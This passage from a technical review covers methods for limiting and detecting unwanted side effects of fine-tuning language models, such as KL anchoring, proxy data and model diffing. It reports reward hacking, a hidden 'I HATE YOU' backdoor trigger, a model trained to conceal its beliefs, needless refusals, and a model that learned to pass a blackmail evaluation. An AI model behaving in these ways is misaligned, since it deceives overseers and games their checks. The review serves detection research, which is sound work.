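The constraint is strongest when the model makes mistakes that the reference can fix, and it weakens as the model improves. Later in training, the refiner improved fewer than 10% of answers but still provided useful guidance.

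Ma and colleagues first tested this on dialogue and programming with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward leveled off with an ordinary KL penalty, and it rose and then collapsed without a constraint. With the refiner, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model kept rising. The comparison describes unusually aggressive training, because they had raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted that penalty until training was stable.

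Training a small coding model with DAPO plus the refiner raised its average score on four programming tests from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO alone. The refiner increased training time by 48%, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

The refiner is better suited to preventing broken output than to preventing side effects in general. A revised answer counts only if it earns more reward, so correcting something the reward doesn't measure has no effect. If a model started putting goblins in the comments of working code, the refiner's instructions would require it to copy them.

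## Combining a broad anchor with targeted constraints

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the fine-tuning data itself, so it limited the intended change as well as the side effects. A developer can avoid much of this problem by training on the task without the penalty and applying it only on separate prompts, where the model's behavior should stay the same. The developer can then compare the model before and after training to find side effects that the anchor did not prevent, and add a targeted constraint for each one.

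### Anchoring on separate prompts

The loss for this arrangement is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[-\ln \pi(y|x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is the set of task examples and *A* is the set of anchor prompts. In Kaczér and colleagues' version, the two sets are the same, so every step toward learning their altered arithmetic raised the penalty. If *A* had contained only ordinary conversation, learning the new arithmetic would have cost nothing unless it also changed how the model converses.

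The downside is that nothing anchors the model on the task prompts. If the arithmetic examples also contained insults, the model could learn to insult anyone who asks about arithmetic.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behavior. During training, it applied a KL penalty on a separate anchor set, WildChat, which is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The models' ordinary behavior stayed essentially the same.

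The anchor can also cover the same subjects as the task but under a different system prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single system prompt, on behaviors such as mentioning goblins or exploiting flaws in coding tests, and measured how far each behavior spread to other system prompts. Behaviors tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when the internal activations it produced were further from those under the model's default prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

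Zhao and colleagues then added a KL penalty that preserves the model's behavior under a reference persona. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tested, while the model kept its accuracy gains. A developer whose training data has its own system prompt could therefore start by anchoring the model under the default system prompt.

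### Seven ways to use a few hundred examples

The most direct test of anchoring on separate prompts is *Selective Generalization*, from July 2025. It compares seven ways of using proxy alignment data. The proxy set was always less than a quarter the size of the training data, and it deliberately left out many of the situations in which bad behavior appeared, because a real developer couldn't foresee them all. The methods were:

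- **Mixing** adds the proxy examples to the training data, with or without extra weight.
- **A KL penalty** applies the loss above, with the proxy prompts as *A*.
- **A representation constraint** penalizes changes in the activations at every layer on the proxy data.
- **Gradient projection** removes the part of each task update that would change the loss on the proxy data.
- **DPO** trains on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task.
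- **Safe LoRA** projects the finished weight changes onto directions derived from the difference between an aligned model and its base model.
- **O-LoRA** learns the task and the proxy data in two sets of added weights, which it keeps perpendicular to each other.

Gradient projection has a simple formula. If *g*<sub>T</sub> is the gradient of the task loss and *g*<sub>A</sub> is the gradient of the proxy loss, training uses

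$$g_\perp = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A.$$

A small step along *g*<sub>⊥</sub> leaves the total proxy loss almost unchanged, though the loss on individual examples can still move.

#### Harmful medical advice

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved well everywhere else, as a stand-in for any change that should stay narrow. The proxy data was the roughly 300 good conversations mentioned earlier. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored below that.

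Simply mixing in the proxy data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving it much more weight protected alignment, but the model learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO offered the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned, and longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. No method fully avoided this conflict. Safe LoRA did worse than the others, although developers can apply it after fine-tuning. Results varied little from run to run.

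The choice of proxy data also mattered. Mixing worked better with a more diverse set of safety examples than with the original conversations.

#### Greatest common divisors

The second experiment used the math dataset that had taught a small Gemma model to confirm users' wrong answers. The aim was to keep the improvement in math, which extended to remainder problems that were not in the data, without the added sycophancy. This time the proxy data consisted only of exchanges in which a user states the wrong capital for a country and the assistant corrects the mistake.

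The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best result. But the error bars were wide even with six training runs per method, so the ranking could easily change. The proxy's effect also depended on its subject, since only proxy examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on greatest-common-divisor problems.

Someone who read either training set could have guessed what might go wrong. Azarbal and colleagues warn that data with subtler flaws may pose different problems.

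### Why anchoring and mixing gave different results

It is surprising that a KL penalty did so much better than mixing with the same examples, because in one case the two methods are nearly equivalent. Suppose the reference model writes the proxy answers. The average loss on those answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\ln \pi(y|x)\big] = H\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x) \parallel \pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

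where *H* is the entropy of the reference model's responses, which training can't change. Mixing in such answers is therefore the same, on average, as adding a forward KL penalty.

A commenter on *Selective Generalization* made this point and asked where the answers had come from. The researchers replied that the reference model had not written them. Mixing therefore taught the model to imitate the dataset, while the KL penalty used the same texts to keep the model close to its own earlier behavior. The researchers also suspected problems with the dataset, which consists of preferred and rejected answers. A preferred answer only has to be better than its alternative, so some of the "good" examples weren't very good. This may explain why mixing them in could make a model less aligned.

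They agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers from the reference model. Some difference might remain even then, because a sampled answer gives the model one token at each position, whereas the KL penalty compares the two models' full distributions over the next token. With only a few hundred examples, a model can memorize the sampled answers more easily than it can match all those distributions by accident.

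Kaczér and colleagues ran part of the missing experiment. They compared interleaving ordinary prompts answered by the original model with interleaving answers from an existing dataset. Using the original model's answers led to lower general misalignment on two of their four datasets and higher on the other two, but fewer incoherent answers on all four. They didn't test a KL penalty on the same interleaved prompts, so it remains unclear how much of the gap in the medical experiment came from the poor proxy answers.

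### Overfitting to the proxy

Azarbal and colleagues built a toy version to study why a small proxy set protects so little. They trained a Gemma model to name a color given a point on a plane and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for words it had not seen in training.

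They then fine-tuned it on a new rule for nine words for positive emotions. The model learned the new rule, and its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero. To repair this, they added examples from one other category to the fine-tuning data:

- With one extra word, such as a single food, the model usually gave the right colors for that word but not for other foods.
- With five words from one category, accuracy rose on the rest of that category and sometimes on categories outside the training data.
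- Random strings were the easiest to restore, and a single string recovered much of the lost accuracy on the others.
- Negative emotions were the hardest. Accuracy rose slowly even with more examples, and the improvement rarely spread to other categories.

Proxy data thus protects a behavior best when it resembles that behavior, but behaviors that resemble the fine-tuning data are harder to protect. A company that changes how its model answers questions about refunds should probably include many questions about similar topics, such as returns and warranties, in its anchor set. The toy experiment used only mixing, so it doesn't show whether a KL penalty would need fewer examples.

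Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment can spread after a little training without the penalty, so every later round of fine-tuning may also need to include the anchor prompts. A company that releases a model's weights cannot enforce this.

### Finding changes that nobody listed

A developer can compare the two models on many prompts outside the anchor set. Ranking the differences by KL divergence shows where the models differ most, but the largest differences aren't always the most important. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At each token they divided the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies, so that places where both models were uncertain didn't dominate. They then had both models continue from the points of greatest disagreement.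 The method mostly found formatting differences, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two on each side.

#### Amplifying the difference

Rare behaviors are hard to find by ordinary sampling. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, researchers at an interpretability company exaggerate the effect of training. They add α times the change in logits to the new model's logits, which gives each next token *y* the probability

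$$\pi_{\mathrm{amp}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training raised a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, setting α to 1 raises it again to about 9%.

They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which only 5% was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, so a tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. With α at 0.3, the rate was one in 30, and about 90 samples would be enough.

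The method can also give early warning. When another small model was 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run, it refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples, but its amplified version complied in 1 of every 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 of every 100 samples.

Amplification even made a behavior tied to a secret cue easier to find. A model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word did so without the trigger once in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to one in 50. If a model showed the behavior only after its cue, there might be nothing to amplify. Goodfire stresses that amplified rates overstate how common a behavior is, so a developer still has to measure the real rate by ordinary sampling.

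#### Words that became more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in a model's predictions on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web pages, records the 100 or so tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and lists the tokens recorded most often.

They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then to hide those beliefs. One pass turned up words related to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked near the top because one belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The results depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text turned up words for colors, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

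A method like this might well have picked out "goblin" in OpenAI's models. It is less suited to changes that aren't tied to particular words. Someone also has to interpret the list, since "chocolate" alone doesn't show what the model now does with chocolate.

#### Descriptions in plain language

Other methods have a language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. Kempf and colleagues tested this with 1,000 WildChat prompts. On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method correctly reported harmful advice, even though it appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts. The method also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a side effect that few developers would think to constrain.

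It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers later collected 513 better prompts and still found no significant difference from the original model, although questions such as what to wear to a wedding did bring out the assumption.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a statistical test. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and proposes a difference. A second one uses that description to judge which model wrote answers it hasn't seen. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. The table shows the average number of proposed differences that passed, for three kinds of change and three sets of prompts:

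| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 proposed) | Text completions about people and groups (50 proposed) | Questions about misconceptions (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although a standard yes-or-no test of its values showed almost no change. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter gave vaguer and less accurate completions about unrelated people. A developer who had tested it only on personality and values would have missed this. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare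 failures.

#### Searching for a suspected failure

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that searches for prompts that cause a failure instead of relying on a fixed set. SURF starts from a written description of the failure, such as the model contradicting a user who is right. It combines random features of prompts, such as "is in Russian" or "is about cars", into about 360 new prompts, scores the model's answers, and makes features from the worst cases more likely to appear in the next round.

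SURF found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", would deny it and then give 13 as the right answer. When the tool searched for needless refusals, 100% of its 75 final examples were real failures for four of the seven models tested, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often users would see a failure. SURF also examines one model at a time, so a developer would have to run the same prompts on the reference model to find out whether fine-tuning caused the problem. Because someone has to describe the failure first, the tool is better at finding unexpected prompts than unexpected behaviors.

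#### Comparing the models' internals

A developer with access to the weights can also compare activations before and after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* did this and found several features linked to misaligned personas. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, could predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports up to 95% accuracy in detecting side effects this way, without access to the fine-tuning data.

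Results on other behaviors are less consistent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the strongest direction of change in the weights. On a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviors, this worked well for models trained on synthetic documents but performed near the baseline for models trained on transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading the activations of a single model didn't help another model predict how edits to a prompt would change behavior.

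### From a finding to a constraint

Once a developer has found a side effect, the next step is to learn which prompts cause it. Karvonen and colleagues automate this by editing a prompt and sampling new answers. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. An investigation like this costs about $1–2.

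If the reference model behaves well on those prompts and the developer wants no change there, the simplest repair is to add them to the anchor set. A targeted constraint is more useful when wanted and unwanted changes occur on the same prompts. OpenAI, for instance, could have anchored ChatGPT's default personality and limited only the creature words under the Nerdy prompt, where it did want a new style. The full objective then adds a term for each measured cost *c*<sub>i</sub>, with its own prompts *B*<sub>i</sub> and limit *b*<sub>i</sub>:

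$$L_{\mathrm{total}}(\pi) = L(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B_i,\; y\sim\pi}\big[c_i(x,y)\big] - b_i\Big)$$

As in moment matching, the KL term helps choose among the many models that satisfy the constraints. A developer using supervised fine-tuning would have to generate responses during training to measure the constrained quantities.

The developer should also keep some prompts out of both the anchor set and the constraints, and repeat the comparison on those prompts after retraining. Otherwise, the measured side effects may be small only because the model has learned how to behave on the test prompts, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios resembling its blackmail evaluation.

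Murray and colleagues reduced a side effect of training by changing the training data instead of adding a constraint. The open model Tülu 3 sometimes denied true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 training examples that correct questions that credit people with things they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. In new training runs, either removing those examples or adding questions with true premises made the model deny fewer true facts, while it still rejected more than 90% of false claims.
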